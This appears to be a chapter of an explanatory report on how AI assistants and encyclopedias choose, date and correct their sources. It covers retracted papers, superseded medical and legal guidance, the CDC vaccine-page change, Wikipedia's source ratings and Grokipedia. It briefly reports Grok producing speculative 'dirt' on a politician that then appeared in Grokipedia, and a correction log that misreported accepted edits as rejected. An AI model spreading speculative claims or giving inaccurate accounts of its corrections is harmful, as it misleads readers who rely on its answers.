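Retracted papers cause a similar problem to outdated ones, though they were usually unsound from the start. The journal announces the retraction after copies have spread, and an indexed copy may carry no warning. Checking that a cited paper exists doesn't reveal whether it has been retracted.

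In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five recent cases. One was Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which set off the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. For each paper, the researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether a journal had retracted the paper and why.

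ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are sold as research tools, did this for none of them. Even in the overviews and lists of articles, where the user hadn't named a paper, the tools included retracted work without a warning. This happened for 2 papers with Microsoft Copilot, the fewest, and 8 with SciSpace, the most. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because several rely on their own databases and don't regularly update them from the services that record retractions.

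The researchers assessed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health and returned data for only some of the papers. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles, although the paper gives no figures for either. A doctor who asked a general question was therefore fairly unlikely to get a retracted study, but one who asked about a particular study might not have learned that it had been retracted.

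The scoring was strict in that a tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it. It was generous to tools that left a paper out of an overview, since they may simply not have found it. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools precisely, and the versions tested are old, but all nine tools had the same failure.

Labenbacher and colleagues think research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or clearly label them. They think general assistants may do better to keep the papers and label them, because people also study the history of science. For example, someone who asks how the vaccine scare began needs to hear about Wakefield's paper.

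### Searching for newer guidance

An assistant with search tools can look for a newer document instead of relying on what an operator loaded. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* with 721 multiple-choice questions. They built each question from two guidelines that the same organisation published on the same topic in different years. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

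They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can search the medical literature.

| Model | Tools | Accuracy on current guidance | Accuracy on earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
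| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

On questions about current guidance, the tools raised GPT-5's score by 5.6 points in one case and lowered it by 3.2 in the other. The scores without tools are seven to nine points higher here than in the paper's main results, apparently because this comparison leaves out invalid answers, so differences of a point or two mean little. The tools helped most on questions about what an earlier guideline had recommended, but even with them GPT-5 got only about half of those questions right.

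Guan and colleagues describe a case in which the model found the right guideline but still answered incorrectly. They blame conflicts among the sources in its prompt, to which a web search had added other documents. Finding the current document is therefore not enough, because a person or a system also has to keep older ones from influencing the answer.

### Ranking newer documents higher

The simplest way to do that is to give newer documents a higher rank. Ahmed and colleagues tested a formula that scores each document as

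score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. With accurate dates, this ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen and GPT-4o in medicine and law. For GPT-4o in medicine, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. In all four comparisons, the models still lost more than half of their correct answers.

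The formula may explain part of this modest result. Suppose the documents in an index span 40 years. A guideline that is four years newer than its predecessor gains 0.1 in recency, which adds 0.05 to its score. The old guideline cancels this gain if its similarity to the question is 0.1 higher. In an easier test with clean dates, a rule that favoured the newest document reduced GPT-4o's lost answers from 16 out of 66 to none.

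Both methods need correct dates. Without dates, the formula's effect ranged from improving results by four points to worsening them by one. With wrong dates, it never chose the current document. Dates can easily become wrong. For example, if a librarian fixes a typo in the 2019 leaflet and uploads it again, the file may carry this year's date.

Favouring new documents can also lower the ranking of old ones that still apply. Xu's scoring formula halves a document's freshness score every 30 days while the document is valid and fixes it at 0.05 once the document has expired. Taken literally, the formula rates a policy still in force after 130 days as less fresh than an expired one, and most of a library's rules are older than that.

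### When the newest document is the wrong one

Some questions need an old document. In *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025) explain that a court hearing a medical case needs medical knowledge from two periods. It judges whether a doctor was negligent by the medical standard at the time of the treatment, because nobody could have followed advice that didn't exist yet. It judges whether the treatment caused the injury by the best knowledge available at the end of the hearings. An assistant would therefore have to search both periods for a single patient. Ishihara and colleagues propose a design for such a system but haven't tested it.

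Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested the idea on German statutes. In one of their cases, an auditor carelessly approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The current cap is €1.5 million, so an assistant that applied today's law would award the company €200,000 too much.

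Prior and colleagues' system reads the date of the events from the question and removes every version of a statute that wasn't in force on that date. It then searches what remains for relevant paragraphs, either by similarity or by having the model choose from the statute's table of contents. They compared this with the model's memory and with web search on questions where the law had changed after the model's training, and on questions where an earlier version of the law applied. The table shows how often each method got the legal outcome fully correct on questions about a single provision.

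| Model | Which law applies | Memory | Web search | Filtered statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than its training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than its training | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | An earlier version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An earlier version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | An earlier version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

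Many of the questions ask whether something was lawful, so a guess is right about half the time. Full marks for the legal reasoning were much rarer. ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks on none of its answers from memory and on about half of its answers with the filter. Removing the filter while keeping the rest of the system greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that much of the improvement came from filtering by date.

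Web search was the least consistent method. On questions where an earlier law applied, it scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (out of 1) for events since late 2014 than for older ones. The filtered system showed no significant difference between the two periods. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour recent pages and so return the current statute even when the question is about the past.

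This method works unusually well for statutes, because a legislature sets the exact day each version takes effect. Medical advice changes more gradually. Ishihara and colleagues note that contradictory expert views can coexist for some time before a new one becomes generally accepted, so a filter would need an end date for the older view when nobody has announced one.

### Keeping track of versions

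If some users need old versions of a document, the operator has to store them so that the assistant doesn't use them to answer questions about the present. This is a constant problem for software documentation, because many people run old releases and need instructions that match them.

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) presents a system that records which files are versions of the same document, their order and what changed between them. When a user names a version, the system searches only that version. In a test of 100 questions on 34 files of software documentation, ordinary retrieval answered 58% correctly and the version-tracking system answered 90%. On the 20 questions about a specific version, accuracy rose from 55% to 100%.

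Tracking also helps with changes that no document mentions. If someone asks when a function disappeared, the only evidence may be that one version of the manual describes it and the next doesn't. Ordinary retrieval searches for text that is there, so its accuracy on such questions was only 0% to 10%. The new system got 60%, although the test had only ten questions. The benefit also depended on the model, and with the smallest one, overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 55%.

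A document can also contain facts that expire at different times. The library's page on room bookings might give a fee that changes annually and an address that hasn't changed in fifty years. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) therefore splits documents into single facts and gives each its own validity period. The paper compares this method with ordinary retrieval and with a filter that admits only documents dated within 180 days of the time in question.

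| Method | Retrieved facts valid at the time | Relevant facts found | Answers with conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 84.0% | 49.7% | 16.1% |
| Filter by document date | 92.1% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Validity period for each fact | 93.1% | 34.3% | 7.2% |

Filtering by document date missed nearly all the relevant facts, because a fact that is true today often comes from a document several years old. Tracking the facts avoided this but still found about a third fewer relevant facts than ordinary retrieval. The paper's text reports no loss of recall, but its table contradicts this. An operator has to decide whether missing a current fact is worse than including an expired one, and the answer may be different for a list of reading groups than for a list of drug doses.

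### When an official body reverses itself

To use any of these methods, someone has to know when a document stopped applying. The library decides when its loan rules change, but if a document makes a claim about the world, a new official page may not be a good reason to drop the old one.

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on autism and vaccines, as reported in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The page had said that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. The new version said that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*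 quotes CDC officials as saying political appointees made the change without consulting the relevant staff.

A health department spokesman defended the new text to the Los Angeles Times (2025), saying that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link and that the site now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Sean O'Leary, who chairs the infectious disease committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told the paper that he no longer knew whether the CDC could be trusted.

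How the new wording reaches an assistant's users probably depends on how its corpus is updated. A system that copies its source websites every week, as the San José library's chatbot does with the library's sites, would replace the old text within days. An assistant with the CDC on its allow-list could retrieve the new text immediately, and one that prefers official sites might rank it first. If an operator had saved a copy of the page, the assistant would keep using the old wording until someone deleted the copy. In each case, the assistant would present one side of the dispute because of a setting someone chose for other reasons.

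Automatic version tracking could make matters worse. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' system, a newer claim with at least two sources replaces an older one that contradicts it, however many sources the older one has. That works for the name of a company's chief executive. But if a second government website repeated the CDC's new wording, the same rule could replace the conclusion of decades of research. The system would label the conflict "contested" only if neither side had enough sources. Zerhoudi and colleagues say their system isn't designed for coordinated misinformation, which needs human review.

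Removing the old page from a corpus treats the CDC's change as a correction. Keeping the old page and leaving out the new one treats the change as an error. Keeping both without comment wrongly implies that the science is evenly balanced. An operator can't avoid this choice by always using the latest official version, since that amounts to removing the old page.

The policy of deferring to a national health agency has some merit, because most operators have no medical expertise, and a company that overruled the agency whenever it disagreed would be exercising a lot of power with little accountability. But if every assistant follows the agency automatically, whoever controls the agency's website also controls the assistants' answers, even when the agency bypasses its own experts.

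The operator can ask what the official body has authority over. A legislature can change the law by voting, a library can change its billing period by announcing it, and the CDC can change its own recommendations. The CDC has no authority over whether vaccines cause autism, so on that question the operator should look at the evidence, which supports the old wording. Saying that a link is "not ruled out" also sets a standard that almost no medical claim could meet, because studies can show that a link is very unlikely but can't prove that it is impossible.

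The Center for Global Development describes how the CDC moved several childhood vaccines from a universal recommendation to "shared clinical decision-making", which leaves more of the choice to parents and doctors. An assistant needs the new guidance to tell a parent what the CDC recommends. But the change doesn't settle whether a child should have the vaccine, and good evidence may still support the older recommendation.

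The same distinction applies to less political reversals. When the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the routine age for starting mammograms from 50 to 40, its earlier statement no longer described its position. But the American College of Physicians still recommends starting at 50. If the operator marks "start at 50" as superseded, rather than just the task force's old statement, an assistant will leave out a view that a major medical body still holds.

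An operator could handle such cases by stopping automatic updates for a short list of sensitive pages and asking a named expert to review each change. The old text would stay in the corpus with a label such as "CDC position until 19 November 2025". The assistant could then report what the agency used to say and what it says now, and tell the user which position the research supports.

### Who sets the review date?

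An author or publisher usually learns first that a document is out of date, but only the operator can remove it from the index. For German law, even the dates of changes are hard to get, because the government provides no authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes. Prior and colleagues took the past versions they used from a privately run website.

Labenbacher and colleagues say that scientists who use AI tools are ultimately responsible for the accuracy of their articles. They also want developers to check references automatically against the retraction records in Crossref and PubMed, two large databases of research papers. It's reasonable to expect a scientist to look up a paper before citing it, but not to expect a library patron to check whether a leaflet is current, because the patron would have to ask the library. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal put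 the duty of care on the operator, which seems right for any assistant that explains its operator's own rules.

The operator can divide the work by giving every document an owner, a review date and, if known, an end date. The owner should be someone who would hear about a change anyway, such as the librarian in charge of loans. An end date can trigger automatic removal, but a review date should only remind the owner to reread the document, since most documents will still be accurate. OpenAI's expiry setting is unsuitable for this because it applies to a whole collection, and a reading guide may last ten years while a holiday timetable lasts two weeks.

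How often to review documents depends on the subject. Ishihara and colleagues quote Shigeto Yonemura, an expert in Japanese medical law, who estimates that about 20% of authoritative medical material becomes outdated within five years. If that happens at a steady rate, it is a little over 4% a year. At that rate, one or two of the library's forty documents would become outdated each year, and a librarian could find them in an afternoon. In a medical corpus of 100,000 documents, more than 4,000 would become outdated each year, so its operator would need publishers to notify it of changes.

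The reminder should arrive well before the system automatically removes a document. If the loan rules expired on a Sunday and nobody had loaded new ones, the assistant might have no library document to use on Monday and answer questions about late books from what it learned in training.

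## How do encyclopedias and textbooks make the same choices?

Encyclopedia editors and school boards were choosing sources long before AI assistants existed. Like the city library, they have to decide which documents to trust, how much room to give a disputed view, who fixes mistakes and when to revise. Some work in public under written rules, so an outsider can follow a decision from the first proposal to the result.

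### Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and almost anyone can edit most of its articles. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes two of the three policies that limit what editors may add. The verifiability policy requires editors to be able to attribute information to a reliable published source. The ban on original research stops them from adding their own analysis or combining sources into a new conclusion. An assistant could easily break that ban. If it retrieved one page about budget cuts and another about late fines, it might tell a patron that the cuts ended the fines, although neither page supports this.

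The third policy is the neutral point of view. Editors state undisputed facts directly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. When reliable sources contradict each other, editors have to describe the disagreement instead of settling it. In an article on breast cancer screening, they would report that an American panel recommends starting at 40 and that Britain's health service waits until at least 50. An assistant can't describe this disagreement if its corpus includes only one of the two recommendations.

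Wikipedia's neutrality policy includes a rule of due weight, which gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't mention modern belief in a flat Earth, which is covered in a separate article. The rule applies even to views that are true. In 2003 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, even if an editor can prove it.

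Due weight therefore depends heavily on which sources count as reliable. Suppose 20 articles discuss ending late fines, 12 in favour and 8 against, so the opposing view has a 40% share. If editors decide that the newspaper behind 6 of the opposing articles is unreliable, 2 out of 14 remain, and the same rule now gives the opposing view only 14% of the space. Editors aren't supposed to exclude a source merely for being biased, so most disputes are about whether the source is accurate.

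### How Wikipedia deprecates a source

Editors record the results of these disputes on a page called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable", "deprecated" and "blacklisted". The page covers only sources that come up repeatedly, so a publisher's absence isn't evidence that it is reliable or unreliable. The list had 880 websites when *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) used it to compare encyclopedias.

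Some ratings apply only to certain subjects. According to *Perennial sources list*, a wiki article about the system, editors consider Rolling Stone generally unreliable on politically and socially sensitive issues. They rate the New York Post as marginally reliable for entertainment and generally unreliable for everything else. An allow-list that admits or blocks whole websites can't make such distinctions.

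To deprecate a source, a Wikipedia editor opens a "request for comment", a structured public discussion, on a noticeboard about reliable sources. The restrictions apply only if the discussion ends in consensus, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. Volunteers who close a discussion are supposed to weigh the arguments, not just count votes.

The best-known case began in January 2017, when an editor proposed that Wikipedia stop using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid. Supporters complained of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and invented stories. Opponents replied that the paper was sometimes reliable, that it might have been better in the past, and that other papers were just as bad. After a month, the volunteers who closed the discussion found a consensus that the Mail was generally unreliable and that editors should generally not use it as a reference. Software began warning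 editors who tried to link to it, and volunteers started reviewing about 12,000 existing links. The Mail called the decision politically motivated and pointed out that only a few dozen editors had voted for it. A second discussion in 2018 confirmed the result.

Few people voted on a decision that affects so many readers, but anyone could have joined in. The whole argument is still online, including the case for keeping the paper.

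In 2018 editors did the same to Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site. Under its entry in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*, editors may no longer cite it for facts but may still cite it for its own opinions. A library could apply this rule to the councillor's column, using it as evidence of what the councillor thinks but not as a source for lending figures.

Editors can reopen a decision if circumstances change, new evidence appears or someone has a new argument. They have done this with archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, including pages that have since disappeared. They lifted an earlier restriction on it in 2016. In February 2026 they were debating it again when evidence emerged that the site's operator had tampered with stored pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with a blogger's name. Two days later the discussion closed with a consensus to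 deprecate the site, remove links to it and put it on the spam blacklist. Checking the original publishers' reputations wouldn't have revealed the tampering, because the publishers had done nothing wrong.

### Is Wikipedia biased?

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, has become its most prominent critic. In 2025 he published nine theses for reforming it, summarised in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's volunteers. Sanger argues that Wikipedia favours a "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive" perspective and that "consensus" hides legitimate dissent. He wants to abolish source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject, each with a declared framework.

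Sanger also complains that editors rewrote his original neutrality rules to forbid false balance, according to California Insider's *He Cofounded Wikipedia, Now He Says the Site Needs a Radical Change*. The rules did change in emphasis. Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy called for writing that both supporters and opponents of an idea could accept. Supporters of a minority view may well not accept an article that gives it 5% of the space because reliable sources do the same. But Wales was already defending proportional treatment in 2003. The original text also aimed to satisfy only "essentially rational people", not ideologues who would accept only their own view, and either version requires someone to decide whose objections count.

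The source ratings are harder to assess for bias. Editors have blacklisted Breitbart News and the Heritage Foundation, which are both conservative, but they also restrict sources on the left, such as Occupy Democrats and Rolling Stone. A better test than counting the sources on each side would be to check whether editors rate conservative outlets lower than other outlets with similar records of accuracy. A count could mislead because one side's outlets may make more mistakes.

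Some evidence suggests that the articles themselves are slanted. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, David Rozado found that Wikipedia tends to describe right-leaning public figures somewhat more negatively than left-leaning ones. This could reflect bias among editors, bias in the news sources they use, or differences in what the figures did.

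Another concern is who the editors are. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) examined 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects, and recorded 800 pairings of an article with one of its most active editors. In 14.2% of these, the editor publicly identified as female. Where location data existed, 67.9% of editors were in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. Discussions of controversial articles more often involved disputes over sources, accusations of bias and small groups dominating the page. The gender figure is uncertain because some editors don't disclose their gender. A narrow group of editors could still write a fair article, but they are more likely to be unaware of sources published elsewhere.

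The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, makes a more specific complaint. Its 2026 report *Damage Done*, a follow-up to an earlier one on anti-Israel editing, argues that Wikipedia has banned some biased editors but left their work in place without reviewing it. ADL is a party to the dispute because Wikipedia's editors rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in 2024. Outsiders can still check its complaint, since Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit. The complaint also applies to any grounding corpus, because replacing a curator doesn't remove the documents the curator chose.

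In June 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger. The Signpost (2026) reports that the volunteer who closed the discussion found "clear consensus" that Sanger had recruited outsiders to influence debates on the site. Sanger had used X to seek support for a proposed group on intellectual diversity. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, he replied that a clique of "ideologically motivated bullies" controls the site and bans anyone who doesn't conform.

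An active editor answered Sanger in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*. The editor accepts that Wikipedia has gaps and biases, but argues that Sanger's plan to end anonymity for senior volunteers would endanger intellectual freedom. In 2025, House Republicans demanded information about editors over articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and a leaked Heritage Foundation plan proposed exposing editors' identities.

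A rule against recruiting supporters makes sense when whoever turns up decides the outcome. But the ban also keeps Sanger out of the discussions where editors could change the rules he objects to.

### Britannica's expert editors

At Encyclopaedia Britannica, paid editors commission articles from specialists, check them and decide on changes. Readers can suggest corrections online but can't make them. Many articles name their authors, so a reader knows whose judgment an article reflects, which is rarely true of Wikipedia. But Britannica doesn't publish the arguments behind its choices. If an editor and a contributor disagreed about how much space to give a minority view, a reader would see only the result.

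In 2005 the journal Nature asked experts to compare Wikipedia and Britannica articles on 42 science topics without knowing which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica called the study fatally flawed, partly because some reviewers had received excerpts instead of whole articles, and Nature refused to retract it. The comparison is very old and covered only science, so it is weak evidence about contested political subjects. It did show that paid experts and a large group of volunteers could reach broadly similar accuracy by very different methods.

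### Grokipedia's sources

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. Grok, the company's language model, writes the articles and chooses their citations. Grokipedia is like an assistant that has answered each question once and published the answer, so it is unusually easy to study.

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of its launch. They used Wikipedia's own ratings to compare the articles' citations with those in the matching Wikipedia articles.

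| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

An analysis that DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* found a wider gap on controversial topics, where 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's.

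Judging sources by Wikipedia's list favours Wikipedia, much as grading answers by PolitiFact's verdicts favoured models that drew on PolitiFact. Someone who agrees with Musk about Wikipedia would probably reject the list too. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected to Wikipedia, though he did this research independently. To avoid relying on Wikipedia's list, the researchers repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites with very low scores made up 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, three times their share of Wikipedia's. These included 42 citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which the matching Wikipedia articles never cited. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias use.

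The researchers also found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations between Grok and users of X. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok's answer included a caveat that some of it was speculative, but one of its claims ended up near the beginning of Grokipedia's article about him. Such a citation can pass a faithfulness test, because the cited page contains the claim.

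Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined a later version of Grokipedia, from September 2026. They took 1,000 subjects from Wikipedia's list of most-edited pages and had a language model sort almost 600,000 citations by type of source. News and academic works together made up 70.1% of Wikipedia's citations. Both had smaller shares on Grokipedia, where news made up 30.9% of citations, compared with 43.5% on Wikipedia, and academic work about 10%, compared with about 27%. The share of citations to material from ordinary internet users was 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the share to publications by think tanks and non-profit organisations was 2.7 times as large. In articles on history and society, academic sources supplied an average of 36% of the citations on Wikipedia and 14% on Grokipedia.

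This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. But that study classified websites, while the later one classified individual works. In the later study, about 10% of Wikipedia's citations linked to Google Books or the Internet Archive, and many of those were to scholarly books, which a count of academic websites would miss. Grokipedia had also changed between the two studies, and the later one covered only heavily edited subjects.

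The source types don't measure quality, since a government report can be better than a journal article. The classification is also imperfect, as a second model agreed with the first on 81.8% of a test sample. The result still shows how two encyclopedias can rely on different kinds of authority for the same subject. Preferring a think tank's report to a historian's book can be a value choice even if both are accurate.

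Grokipedia seems to exaggerate differences between politicians more than it favours one party. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if it had a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. On both sites, biographies of more conservative politicians read as if they had more conservative authors, but this trend was about twice as steep on Grokipedia.

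### How Grokipedia handles corrections

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, and Grok decides whether to accept them. By early 2026, Grok was mainly reviewing its own suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

The reviews stopped on about 24 April. Before then, a typical suggestion received a decision in about three minutes. For *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) checked 34,519 pages and found 13,002 suggestions still waiting. One was the undisputed fact that SpaceX, another Musk company, had sold shares to the public in June. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the reviews stopped, and found no changes to the text.

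The public log of past decisions was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted suggestions as rejected because the software could no longer find the sentences they referred to. In several cases, the suggested changes were still in the articles.

*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that updates resumed in late September. Adair, who founded PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, though only seven seemed to be pure inventions. Another Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors and was an eighth as long, but it emphasised trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find the kind of material they miss. Sanger shares many of Musk's complaints about Wikipedia, but in an early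 review, *Grokipedia*, he found that several errors came from bad sources the software had used uncritically.

These problems can spread to assistants. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. An assistant that searched the web that summer could therefore have retrieved a Grokipedia article without any sign that corrections had stopped.

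### How Texas approves a textbook

In Texas, an elected State Board of Education decides what schools must teach and which materials receive state approval. It first adopts curriculum standards for each subject. The public can comment on proposed standards. *Public Comment Period for Proposed New CTE TEKS*, a notice about standards for career and technical courses, gives people 30 days. Publishers write their textbooks to cover the standards, so the standards shape a textbook well before anyone reviews it.

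A 2023 law, House Bill 1605, created the current system for reviewing materials, and Texas State Board of Education's *SBOE Opens Public Comment for Submitted Instructional Materials* (2024) announced the first public comment period under it. The latest procedure has 58 steps, set out in Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026). The main stages are:

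1. The agency drafts a scoring guide for each subject and revises it after focus groups and public comment. The board then approves it.
2. Publishers submit materials. The agency proposes which ones to review, and the board can add others by majority vote.
3. Board members help choose the reviewers. They can veto applicants for the panels that judge quality, and they nominate people for the panels that judge suitability, which includes compliance with state laws. Reviewers may not communicate with the publishers.
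4. Reviewers check the materials against the standards and look for factual errors. At the same time, members of the public can read the materials, send comments and speak at a hearing.
5. Publishers receive the findings and can appeal, correct errors or supply new content.
6. The board votes to approve each product, propose its rejection or take no action. Publishers of products it proposes to reject get a chance to revise them before a final vote.

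Publishers and the public can object in different ways. Parents, teachers and other members of the public had until 31 July 2026 to comment, according to ATPE's *Make your voice heard on instructional materials before July 31*. Only publishers can appeal the reviewers' findings. They can challenge scores on up to a quarter of the quality criteria, and they can add content to meet the standards only if the original version already reached 75% of the required coverage. A parent whose objection fails can complain to a board member or vote for someone else at the next election.

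School districts don't have to use approved materials, but they have a financial reason to. Wiggins (2024) reports in *SBOE initially approves new instructional materials process under HB 1605* that districts receive an extra $40 per student for using them, and another $20 for approved materials that are free to copy and adapt.

The board's decisions are still controversial, even though its rules are public. In November 2024 the board voted eight to seven to approve Bluebonnet Learning, a set of state-owned lessons that includes Bible stories in reading classes for young children. Texas Scorecard reported that the board's chairman, Aaron Kinsey, described the review as a way to ensure that materials are "a reflection of Texas values". People can object to that aim, but at least Kinsey stated it openly, whereas the technician who set up the library's assistant didn't state one.

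### One textbook in two states, and one in a Japanese court

In *Two States. Eight Textbooks. Two American Stories.* (2020), the New York Times reporter Dana Goldstein compared California and Texas editions of American history textbooks that had the same publishers and authors. McGraw-Hill's California edition had a note beside the Second Amendment explaining that court rulings have allowed some regulation of guns, while the Texas edition left that space blank. Goldstein traced such differences to state standards, state laws and comments from the panels that review drafts.

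The note was accurate, but leaving it out didn't make anything on the Texas page false, so a fact-checker who read only that edition would have found nothing to correct. Goldstein found the difference by comparing the two books, which is the swapping test for curators applied to print.

Japan's national government screens textbooks before schools can use them. In 1983 the education ministry told the historian Saburo Ienaga to remove a passage about Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that carried out deadly experiments on prisoners in China, from his high-school textbook. The ministry argued that reliable research on the subject didn't yet exist. Ienaga sued, and in 1997 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the order was illegal but upheld the screening system.

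Officials had said their objection was about evidence, and the court found that they had demanded too much evidence. Ienaga could challenge them because they had given him a specific order and a reason. But the case took more than a decade, and many students had left school before he won.

### Comparison with AI assistants

The last column describes common practice, and individual assistants can differ from it a good deal.

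| | Wikipedia | Britannica | Grokipedia | Texas textbooks | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Volunteers, by consensus | Paid editors and invited experts | xAI and its model | An elected board, advised by reviewers | The operator, and often a search engine and the model |
| Are the criteria public? | Yes, in detail | In general terms | Mostly not | Yes, in detail | Rarely in detail |
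| How are minority views handled? | In proportion to reliable sources; tiny minorities usually left out | By editors' and authors' judgment | By the model's judgment | According to state standards and the board | Depends on the corpus, the ranking and the prompt |
| Is the record of decisions visible? | Yes, including edits and debates | Changes partly, debates no | A log of suggestions, with errors | Yes, including reports and votes | Usually not |
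| How are errors corrected? | Almost anyone can edit | Staff review readers' reports | The model reviews suggestions | Publishers make changes and the agency checks them | The operator changes documents or settings |
| Who can appeal? | Any editor who isn't banned | Readers can write to the editors | Readers can only make suggestions | Publishers; the public can only comment | Usually nobody, apart from complaints or a lawsuit |
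| How often does content change? | Constantly | Often, online | Irregularly, with a five-month halt in 2026 | In review cycles, with years between editions | From every few minutes to never |

GOV.UK Chat compares fairly well because its operator has published its test criteria and results, and people can read the guidance it uses. Truth Search AI compares badly on most rows because nobody has confirmed that it restricts its sources.

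Making these decisions openly takes time. Wikipedia's discussion of the Daily Mail took a month, and a Texas review takes most of a year. A small library couldn't hold a public hearing for each of its forty documents, but it could copy the easiest parts of both systems. It could publish its list of sources with a sentence on each disputed one, and state what kind of new evidence would reopen a decision.

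### Fixed pages and changing answers

Every student with the Texas edition sees the same blank space. A parent can photograph the page, a reporter can compare it with California's, and the publisher can't deny what it printed. But an assistant writes a new answer for each person, so two patrons who ask about late fines may read different things, and neither can check what the other saw. Researchers had to collect thousands of answers to learn what assistants told voters about the Senate races.

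A fixed text also makes mistakes easier to catch. Suppose one reader in 100 who meets a mistake recognises and reports it. If 500 people read the same mistaken sentence, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

and one correction then fixes it for everybody. If an assistant instead makes 500 different mistakes for 500 people, each mistake has a 1% chance of a report, and about 495 go unnoticed. The difference is smaller when a bad document causes the mistakes. An old leaflet with the wrong fine will mislead many patrons in the same way, so somebody will probably report it, and a librarian can fix the problem by deleting one file.

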